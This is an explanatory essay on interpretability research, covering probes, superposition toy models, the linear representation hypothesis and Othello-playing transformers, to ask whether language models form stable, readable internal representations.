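# Whether transformer language models develop stable, legible internal structure by themselves

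## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Its developers choose the architecture, the training text and the score that training improves, but not how the network will represent a noun, a city or a false statement in the numbers it computes when making a prediction. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

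A basic question in interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn, is whether those numbers still form an order that people can read and can find again on a second look. Researchers saw signs of such order before the transformer existed. Barez and colleagues describe how, in 2015 and 2016, researchers examined by hand the neurons of recurrent networks, an earlier design for text, and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had programmed the networks to track brackets. Automated tools now find millions of candidate units, and the hard part has become knowing what a find proves.

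### How a transformer computes

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the input, using a table called the embedding matrix that holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the word "record" has the same vector in "the record" and "they record".

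The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a part with the unhelpful name of multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from it and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\mathrm{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each part. The running vector $h$ at each token position is called the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

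Attention moves information between positions. Each attention part has several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares the vector at the current token with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. In the standard design, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes to the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. After one such step, the vector at "record" can contain information about the "the" before it.

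The MLP part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the result by another matrix to return it to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the layer's neurons. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron as a pattern detector with an attached vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

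An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token of input. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and a property is linearly represented if one can read its value by projecting the activation onto such a vector. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents as one unit, usually as a direction. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. It is natural to look for directions because every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through linear maps. There is no similar reason to look for features in individual coordinates, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior.

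### What training rewards, and what nobody designs

The weights, meaning all the numbers in these matrices, start out random. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make the tokens that really came next more probable. Written out, it lowers

$$-\sum_i \log P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th token. Nothing in that sum mentions grammar or truth. It rewards such knowledge only where the knowledge improves a guess, and how much the network can gain depends on its parts. Elhage and colleagues work out the extreme case of a transformer with no layers at all, which can look only at the present token. The best it can do is to learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". With one layer of attention it can also learn patterns in which an earlier token changes what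 the present one predicts.

So training rewards the network for distinguishing "record" the noun from "record" the verb, because different words follow them, but it doesn't directly reward storing the distinction in any particular place or form. The rotated copy of a model scores exactly as well as the original. A model that spread the distinction across a thousand numbers in some complicated way would also score as well, provided the later layers could decode it.

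Any structure inside a transformer language model arises without deliberate design in the sense that nobody designs the code the model uses to represent concepts. People still influence that structure, because they chose an architecture whose layers communicate by adding vectors, and the human-written text the model learns from is full of order. In networks such as the concept bottleneck model, by contrast, designers list the concepts beforehand and force the computation to pass through them.

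### Five claims inside one word

Reports of "structure" tend to conflate five claims: that a property is decodable, that people can interpret the unit carrying it, that the unit tracks content and not only the token, that the finding is stable, and that the model uses the property.

Decodability is the easiest to show. Researchers train a probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines as a classifier that predicts some linguistic property from a model's representations, and measure its accuracy on new text. The accuracy measures how available the information is to that probe, not how large a part the property plays in the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a speech transformer and recovered the identity of the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. They do not conclude that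 the speaker matters more to the model, because the two figures have no common scale.

Legibility is a separate matter because a probe can also succeed by combining hundreds of numbers that mean nothing individually. A unit is legible if a short description lets a person predict when it is active. The unit may be a neuron or a direction, including any direction that a sparse autoencoder (a small network that splits activations into parts without using labels) has extracted. Single neurons often aren't legible, since many respond strongly to several unrelated things. Legibility depends on the reader as well as the network. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a model reuses consistently but that people have no word for, which would be structure but not legible structure.

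A unit can be perfectly legible and still be nearly worthless as evidence. A direction that is active on every occurrence of "bank" has an exact description, but the embedding table supplies it before the first layer runs. A unit that is active for the financial institution and inactive for the river bank is better evidence, because the token alone doesn't determine which meaning the text intends.

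Finding information with a probe does not show that the model uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a toy example. Let the right answer $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the model's last internal state contain $Z$ exactly. Let the score for answer 0 be zero and the score for answer 1 be $Z - 2$. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the model answers 0 every time and is wrong half the time, while a probe on the internal state never errs. The model computes its scores from that state, so any information that affects the scores must be in the state, but information in the state need not affect the answer.

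Philosophers disagree over whether unused information counts as representation, though the empirical question remains whichever definition they choose. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the word, suggests that a decodable pattern in a brain area may not qualify if the area never passes it on, since it would then explain nothing about behaviour. Harding's criteria for language models likewise require that the system use the information to perform some task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the concept to a task makes it less general.

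To answer the question, researchers need to intervene by changing an activation inside a running model and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One version deletes the part of the activation $h$ that lies along a direction $w$, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$. Another version, patching, replaces that part with the corresponding part of the activation for a different input. Neither is conclusive. A deletion may leave the output unchanged because the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and an edit that does change the output may have disturbed something besides its target.

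### Stable with respect to what

"Stable" can mean that a unit keeps its meaning across contexts, stages of training, separate training runs, or runs of the reading tool. In practice, a unit can be stable in one of these senses but not in another.

Structure found in one context may not be stable in another. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 model that cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. Then they told the model that it was "opposite day", and after a few exchanges the false answers lay on the factual side. The direction might only ever have stood for the answer the model was supposed to give, so they fitted a more robust one, with opposite-day examples in its training data, and replayed a conversation about machine consciousness.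 Answers to general science questions stayed roughly where they were, but answers to questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" changed sides. The model's representation of the facts may have changed, or the more robust direction may not have stood for factuality either. Under both readings, the label "factual" fit the direction in one context but not in the other.

Stability over training means that structure stays the same across checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training. A direction may keep changing after what it represents has stopped changing, so a probe fitted at one checkpoint does worse at the next. Barez and colleagues add that a capability can persist while the components that carry it out change.

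Testing stability across training runs requires several models that differ only in the random choices made during training. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, so two seeds give two independent runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run, the earliest from before any training. The seed sets both the starting weights and how the text is divided into batches. Comparing these runs takes some care because rotation does not change a model's behaviour, so two runs could contain the same arrangement of features without any direction having the same coordinates in both.

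Finally, one can keep the model fixed and repeat the reading. If two sparse autoencoders trained on the same frozen model extract different directions, the disagreement comes from the tool, and anyone using that tool to compare two models has to account for it first. Changing the method used to derive the directions can also change the result. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) derived directions for telling apart three kinds of failure in Llama-3.1-8B, once from probes and once by contrasting groups of activations. The two sets of directions were clearly different but classified failures almost equally well, at 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with 34.6% for a random control, so accuracy did not show which set, if either, was the model's own.

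### Three rival explanations

Suppose a study reports a positive result. Before anyone credits the trained network with it, three other explanations have to fail.

Structure that seems to be in the model may come from the tool used to read it. A probe is a trained model, and van der Wal and colleagues note that an ordinary probe can learn to map even random representations to the correct labels. Researchers measure this with control tasks, which use random labels that only the probe can have learned. Tools that need no labels may also mislead, because a person who looks at twenty examples of anything will usually find a theme.

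The input text may already have had the structure. Words used in similar ways appear in similar contexts, and static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words around it, show linear structure without any transformer. If training copies this structure into the activations, then structure did form inside the network without a designer, but under this explanation the network added nothing to what a table of word counts would contain.

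The architecture may also supply the structure without training. A network with random weights still starts from a different vector for each token, the residual stream still carries that vector through the layers, and attention still mixes in information from neighbouring tokens. A probe can use all of this. To control for it, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture.

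### An invented example: 95% on nouns and verbs

A hypothetical probe uses activations from a middle layer of a language model to distinguish nouns from verbs, with 95% accuracy on 1,000 words of new text. The figures in this example are made up, except those from one real study.

Suppose a test has 1,000 words, of which 850 are only ever nouns or only ever verbs, like "kitchen", and 150 can be either, like "record", with the more common use accounting for two thirds of the cases. A list giving each word's more common class would get all of the 850 right and 100 of the 150, scoring 95% without a language model. A probe that had picked up grammar might get 810 of the easy words and 140 of the hard ones right, which is also 95%. Shen and colleagues warn against confusing grammatical category with word identity in this way. An average can also hide large differences between taggers, the programs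 that label parts of speech. In *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, Elkahky, Webster and colleagues (2018) collected over 30,000 difficult cases from real text. Taggers that scored within one percentage point of each other on the standard newspaper test, where scores above 97% had long been normal, got between 57% and 75% of these cases right.

The invented figure therefore establishes decodability, but content remains open until somebody scores the 150 ambiguous words separately. Legibility also remains open, because the experimenter supplied the labels "noun" and "verb". The direction might mostly pick out names of people, which one could check by looking at the words that project furthest along it. The test used one kind of text, one checkpoint, one seed and one fit of the probe, so it provides no evidence about stability in any of the four senses. Testing whether the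 model uses the direction would take an intervention. For example, one could take "the record", where the next word is likely to be "was" or "of", and move the activation at "record" to the verb side. If the model relies on the direction, words such as "a" and "the", which follow the verb, should become more probable.

The rival explanations for the probe's score are also plausible. The printed list already matches the probe, which supports the explanation that the input text accounts for the score. If the probe also learned a random assignment of the two labels to words, and reproduced it on new text with 90% accuracy, its ability to memorise would explain much of the score. And if it reached 94% on an untrained copy of the network, training would have added only one percentage point. Even that point could matter if the gain fell entirely on the ambiguous words, where ten more correct answers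 would raise the score from, say, 90 out of 150 to 100.

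## Theory: why training could produce readable directions, and what it leaves open

The noun–verb example assumed that a single direction might separate the two classes. The training score doesn't require such a direction, so if language models have one, something about the data, the architecture or the training process must explain it. The existing explanations are partial, and most come from models small enough to solve on paper. They rest on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

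### Features competing for room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained about the simplest network in which the problem arises. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature, such as "this token refers to a certain famous person". The experimenters write the features into the data, so they know what there is to represent, which nobody knows for a language model. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $h = Wx$, which has only $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The same matrix, transposed, then tries to rebuild the input:

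$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, and the bias $b$ adds a constant to each output. Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction for feature $i$, and the product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is how much feature $j$ leaks into the reading of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance, which stands for how much that feature would help a real network's predictions.

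When a model had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, the number of features it represented depended on their sparsity, meaning how often each was inactive. When every feature was always active, the model represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity it represented only the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. In related experiments, a feature switched abruptly between having no direction, sharing a dimension and having its own dimension as its sparsity or importance changed.

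The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile. Without it, the loss has roughly the form

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first sum rewards giving a feature a full-length direction and the second penalises every overlap, and for a purely linear network it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. With the ReLU, a negative leak costs nothing as long as only one feature is active, because the output becomes zero anyway. A negative bias extends the same treatment to small positive leaks.

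*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case, where two on/off features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The network computes $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. This fails only when both features are on, because $h$ is then zero and both are read as absent. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, the expected error is $2p^2$. Keeping one feature and always reading the other as absent gives an expected error of $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.1$, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 without it.

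The same example shows that a poor score from a linear probe doesn't mean the information is missing. The best linear readout of $h$ explains only half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains 89% at $p = 0.1$.

### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, five directions of length 1 lie 72 degrees apart, so the dot product is $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ between neighbours and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$ between features two steps apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the five readings before the bias are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces the two false positives to zero, and the ReLU removes the negative readings, leaving only feature 1.

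| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the largest reading is for the right feature, but it is too low because the bias is also subtracted from the true signal. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate with longer vectors. Making all five vectors a fifth longer and lowering the bias to −0.45 brings the reading back to 1, although a feature at half strength would then read 0.28 rather than 0.5.

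The network fails in the third row. Features 1 and 3 point largely in opposite directions, so each lowers the other's reading to 0.19, and the bias then reduces both readings to zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, enough to stay above zero after the bias is applied. The output therefore shows the one feature that is absent and neither of the two that are present, and using longer vectors doesn't fix this.

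This matters more when features are often active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, about 10% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If each is active 50% of the time, that share rises to 84%. Superposition needs sparsity because it relies on features rarely being active together.

The middle row shows that some collisions are harmless, because the output is exactly right when two neighbours are active together. This fits what Elhage and colleagues saw when they made features occur together. Training gave such features perpendicular directions when there was room and placed them side by side when there wasn't. With still less room, it merged a pair into one direction for their sum and dropped the difference between them. Someone examining the merged direction might find it readable and never learn that the data contained two features. Larger toy networks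 also formed opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. The team thought this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was perhaps partly peculiar to the toy networks.

### Neurons that respond to several things

If we rotate the pentagon so that feature 1 lies along the first coordinate of $h$, that coordinate takes the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 for the five features. A unit that represents this coordinate therefore responds to all five features. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is the usual explanation for why such neurons are so common in language models.

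Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both coordinates respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular. They also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on layers wide enough to give every feature its own neuron. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and a training penalty that favoured sparse activity kept them there. Counting polysemantic neurons is therefore a poor way to measure superposition, and the count is almost meaningless in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special status.

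### How many features fit

Unlike a two-dimensional space, a space with thousands of dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so the interference between any two features can be tiny. This interference adds up across active features, so a layer is limited by how many features are active at once.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, all equally important and equally frequent, of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow layers split them into a group with directions of ordinary length and a group with almost none. Wider layers represented more of them until, at a critical width, every feature had a direction. That width grows roughly in proportion to

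$$E \log \frac{n}{E}$$

where $E$ is the average number of active features. (The way the loss falls with width also changes there.) Nothing in the data distinguishes one of 10,000 identical features from another, so two runs of a narrow network would presumably drop different ones. When the frequencies were unequal, frequent features were more likely to get a direction. On this account common features should recur from seed to seed more reliably than rare ones.

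A feature can have a direction without being readable along it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the claim that an activation is a sum of feature vectors from the claim that a fixed projection recovers each feature's value. Only the second matches the definition of a linearly represented property. When at most $k$ of $n$ features are active, a width of order $k \log(n/k)$ is enough if the decoder can search for the sparsest combination that explains the activation. A single linear map that works for every possible combination needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$, so doubling the number of active features requires almost four times the width. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

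That guarantee covers even the worst combination of active features, which may never occur in text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, assumes random feature directions and requires only that the readout work with high probability for a given set of active features. A width of order $k \log n$ is then enough. Without noise, the formula gives about 3,060 dimensions for 20 active features out of a million, allowing an error of up to 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and a 1% chance of failure. Large language models are about that wide or wider. But their feature directions are unlikely to be random, and an error of 0.5 is only just small enough to distinguish a feature at full strength from an absent one.

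Garg and colleagues' distinction also applies to probes. Suppose "cat" has the vector $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has the vector $(1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. The probe $(1, -1)$ reads "cat" perfectly because its dot product with the "happy" vector is zero, and $(0, 1)$ reads "happy" perfectly. Neither probe points along the vector of the feature it reads. So even when a probe's direction works for reading a property, adding that direction to an activation may not be the right way to change the property.

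### Why predicting the next token might favour directions

The toy model assumes that each feature is a number multiplied by a vector. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models also represent features this way. The toy model can't support this hypothesis because it assumes the same structure from the start. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the hypothesis from the training objective.

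They assume a set of yes/no concepts behind the text. A context settles some of them and leaves others open: "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. The next token, "king" or "queen", settles both. The model gives each context a vector $f(x)$ and each token an output vector $g(y)$, and the score of a token is the product of the two. So for any context,

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big) = \log \frac{P(\text{king} \mid x)}{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}$$

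If the odds of male against female are the same for royalty as for other people in every context that leaves gender open, then "man" minus "woman" must have the same dot product with each of those context vectors as "king" minus "queen". The two differences therefore agree in every direction that those vectors span, and gender has a direction in that space.

The second argument doesn't need that condition, which real text won't satisfy exactly. Some contexts settle gender, and after them the wrong word should have a probability near zero. The softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities, never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the two words' scores. Many difference vectors could widen this gap, but with a loss of this kind, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in small downhill steps) gradually turns the difference vector towards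 the one direction that separates male from female contexts by the widest margin. Because this direction depends only on the contexts, "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" end up parallel even if the odds never matched.

The proof covers one concept at a time and holds the context vectors fixed. A companion theorem covers the case where both sets of vectors are trained together, starting perpendicular and equally long, and shows that they align. In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means parallel. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages aligned better with related differences between tokens than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations. The mechanism seems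 sound, but I think the theory's main limitation is that it gives every context its own freely adjustable vector. It doesn't include transformer layers, so it doesn't explain how they would compute such vectors from text.

Most of this work uses a formal definition from Park and colleagues. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), Park's group compared pairs of words that differ in one concept. A concept can be linear in three senses: all the pairs differ along a shared direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, or adding a vector changes it in the output. Park and colleagues showed that the three senses coincide under a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles, and found such directions in LLaMA-2 7B for gender, English to French, and country to capital. They also found that the directions of unrelated concepts are nearly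 perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because later work found that random vectors in such a large space are nearly perpendicular too.

Both theories describe only the last activation, just before the output matrix, but experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. For the middle layers, there is only the informal argument based on the fact that layers read the residual stream through linear maps. Elhage and colleagues add that a layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step, whereas other formats would take several.

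### Features that need more than one dimension

Some properties don't fit on a line. If the days of the week lay along one direction from Monday to Sunday, Sunday and Monday would be far apart even though they are adjacent days. A circle keeps them close together but needs two dimensions. Lee and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Other groups found spirals for numbers.

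Whether these are exceptions depends partly on what counts as a feature. A linear probe can read either coordinate of the circle, but neither coordinate alone identifies the day. The circles refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction. No counterexample could refute the weak version, that some features are single directions. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that a claim of linearity should name the model, layer, feature and data, so that an experiment could prove it wrong. Researchers don't yet know how common the exceptions are.

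### What equal predictions fix

Suppose that two models have last activations of the same length $m$ and give identical probabilities after every context. Must their activations match? Comparing the odds of any token $y$ against a reference token $y_0$ gives

$$f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x) \cdot \big(g'(y) - g'(y_0)\big)$$

where the primes mark the second model. If the vocabulary contains $m$ tokens whose differences from $y_0$ point in $m$ independent directions, one can stack those equations and solve them for $f(x)$. The result is $f(x) = A f'(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for every context. If the first model's activations also span all $m$ dimensions, $A$ has an inverse. The two models then have the same representations up to a linear map, a conclusion that Roeder and colleagues reached in 2021 for a broad family of models.

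So if a property can be read from the first model with a vector $w$, it can be read from the second with $A^\top w$. Marconato and colleagues developed this point in 2024. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), their theorem shows that, under specific conditions, such linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none.

The matrix $A$ can stretch and skew as well as rotate. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reverse argument, that applying any invertible matrix to the token vectors and the matching inverse to the context vectors leaves the predictions unchanged. Two perpendicular directions in one model may therefore be 45 degrees apart in the other. Two properties that vary within a plane in the first model also vary within a plane in the second, but equal predictions don't single out any pair of axes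 in that plane. Labels make it possible to find the reading direction for each property in both models, but without them there is so far no reason to prefer one pair of axes to another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims, each with a different definition of when two representations are the same.

Sparsity might supply the missing axes. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ vectors from a large dictionary, and that the vectors are different enough that the sum determines which ones went into it. They prove that no other dictionary of this kind describes the same activations with fewer vectors per input, and that any smaller one sometimes needs at least twice as many. They illustrate this with a person who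 sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". That person can mention both with one word, but needs a second word, for "no sidewalk", to mention a tree on its own.

The proof requires every combination of $K$ features to occur, in sufficiently varied strengths. Language constantly violates this requirement, since a word in a sentence is rarely both a noun and a verb. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the assumption. If the assumption holds, two models could share their features even if all the angles between their dictionary vectors differed, because a linear map changes those vectors but not which features are active on which input.

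### What the experiments should find, if the theory holds

A property that is common in the training text and useful for prediction should be easier to find than a rare one, especially in narrow models. Models from separate training runs should look more alike when compared after a linear map, or by when their features are active, than when compared by their raw coordinates. Deleting a direction should damage other features that overlap with it, so the effect of an intervention should be compared with the effect of intervening on other directions. An untrained network should lack whatever alignment gradient descent produces, although random layers already make some new combinations of their inputs linearly readable.

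Each of these expectations could fail without refuting the theory, because real models depart from its assumptions. Two training runs never give identical predictions, and where the output vectors vary little along some direction, a small difference in the probabilities can accompany a large difference in the activations. The identifiability argument also doesn't cover the middle layers, which most experiments study.

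The theory is weakest on legibility. In the toy model, the features have meanings because the experimenters assigned them. Peng and colleagues' dictionary is the most economical description of the activations, but no theorem guarantees that its entries correspond to things people have words for.

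## Small transformers trained on tasks with a known structure

Experiments can test whether directions in a network's activations match anything people have words for. The cleanest ones train a small transformer on sequences whose source people understand completely, such as the moves of a board game. A short program can compute the exact position after every move, and researchers can check the activations against it. Nobody can write down the true state of affairs behind a page of ordinary text, so if a probe fails on a language model, the model may lack the property or the researchers may have tested for the wrong one.

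*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this reason. It also pointed out that, because the rules determine what can follow from any position, one can work out what a model should predict if the position were different. The transformer is given only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one. A single move doesn't contain the position, so a probe that recovers the position can't be getting it from the embedding table.

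### Othello: recovering the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but not which player owns them, because a disc can change colour many times in a game.

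In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and each of the 60 playable squares was a token with a random starting vector, so the network started with no information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

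The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error of 20.4% at the best layer, not much below the 26.7% they reached on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had an error of only 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on the same layer of a random network. A random network also carries traces of the moves, so if the probe were computing the board from those traces itself, its error should have been low there too.

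The result depended on the training data. A second network, trained on about 140,000 tournament games, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probe's error on it never fell below 9.4%. There were far fewer tournament games, and their players chose moves to win, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of strategic play.

Li and colleagues edited the board encoded in the network's activations to test whether the network used it. They adjusted an activation in small steps until the probe's output changed to a different owner for one square, then let the network finish. They had to repeat the edit at every later layer, because otherwise the next layer partly restored the original board. They then compared the $N$ legal moves on the edited board with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the moves wrongly included or left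 out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. The network can't have memorised which moves are legal on an unreachable board, so these cases are the strongest evidence that it computes legal moves from something like a board.

### The same board with different labels

Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear, which would have been a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same trained weights but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white.

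Suppose a network represents "mine" as +1 and "yours" as −1 along one direction. A black disc is then +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Recovering the disc's colour requires multiplying this value by a number representing whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't multiply two parts of its input. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which is why it succeeded with the original labels.

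In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes were 75.0% accurate with the old labels and 99.6% accurate with the new ones, slightly better than the nonlinear probe with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical figures, and found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello transformer. Nanda and colleagues' control on a random network is harder to interpret. Its accuracy was at most 37%, although always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time on Li and colleagues' data. The control probably understates how accurately the board can be read from a random network, so the earlier comparison is better.

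The new directions also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer, without a step-by-step search. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

Because every part of a transformer adds to the residual stream, researchers can also use a linear direction to trace where information comes from. Some attention heads in this network attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between the two sets of positions every turn. The first layer's heads also write a vector for each played square that points almost opposite to that square's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.86. A probe told empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before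 those heads acted and 98.9% just after. Another direction, which no one had looked for before, marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it for one flipped disc cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, at least one of which involves its internal board. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a cruder method may be enough to find them. Even in these positions, however, editing the internal board changed the network's predictions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

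### Many local rules

The neurons in OthelloGPT suggest that it tracks the board with many narrow rules, rather than with one general rule for every line, as a person would state it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron in an early layer, which Lin and colleagues had found, that roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The neuron handles one small arrangement in one part of the board. A network with thousands of such neurons could keep an accurate, readable board without containing any general rule about trapped discs.

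To measure how far this description goes, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, predicting its activity from at most four successive yes/no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-fitted neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while deleting those neurons sharply reduced its performance.

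Singh and colleagues also tested the rules one at a time. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move there legal, such as a particular diagonal. The move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 in matching cases, where that pattern made the move legal, and by 0.031 in control cases, where a different pattern did. Outside the central squares, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of matching cases, compared with 0.76% of controls. The neurons evidently have some of the specific effects their rules predict, but switching them off usually didn't bring the move's probability close to zero. Other mechanisms must also support the move, and the researchers mention work that found circuits for flipping discs that don't follow such rules.

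The local rules describe how the network computes the board, so they don't weaken the evidence from probes and edits that it represents one. But they make it uncertain whether the board will be right in situations that no rule covers, and two studies have examined this without looking inside the network.

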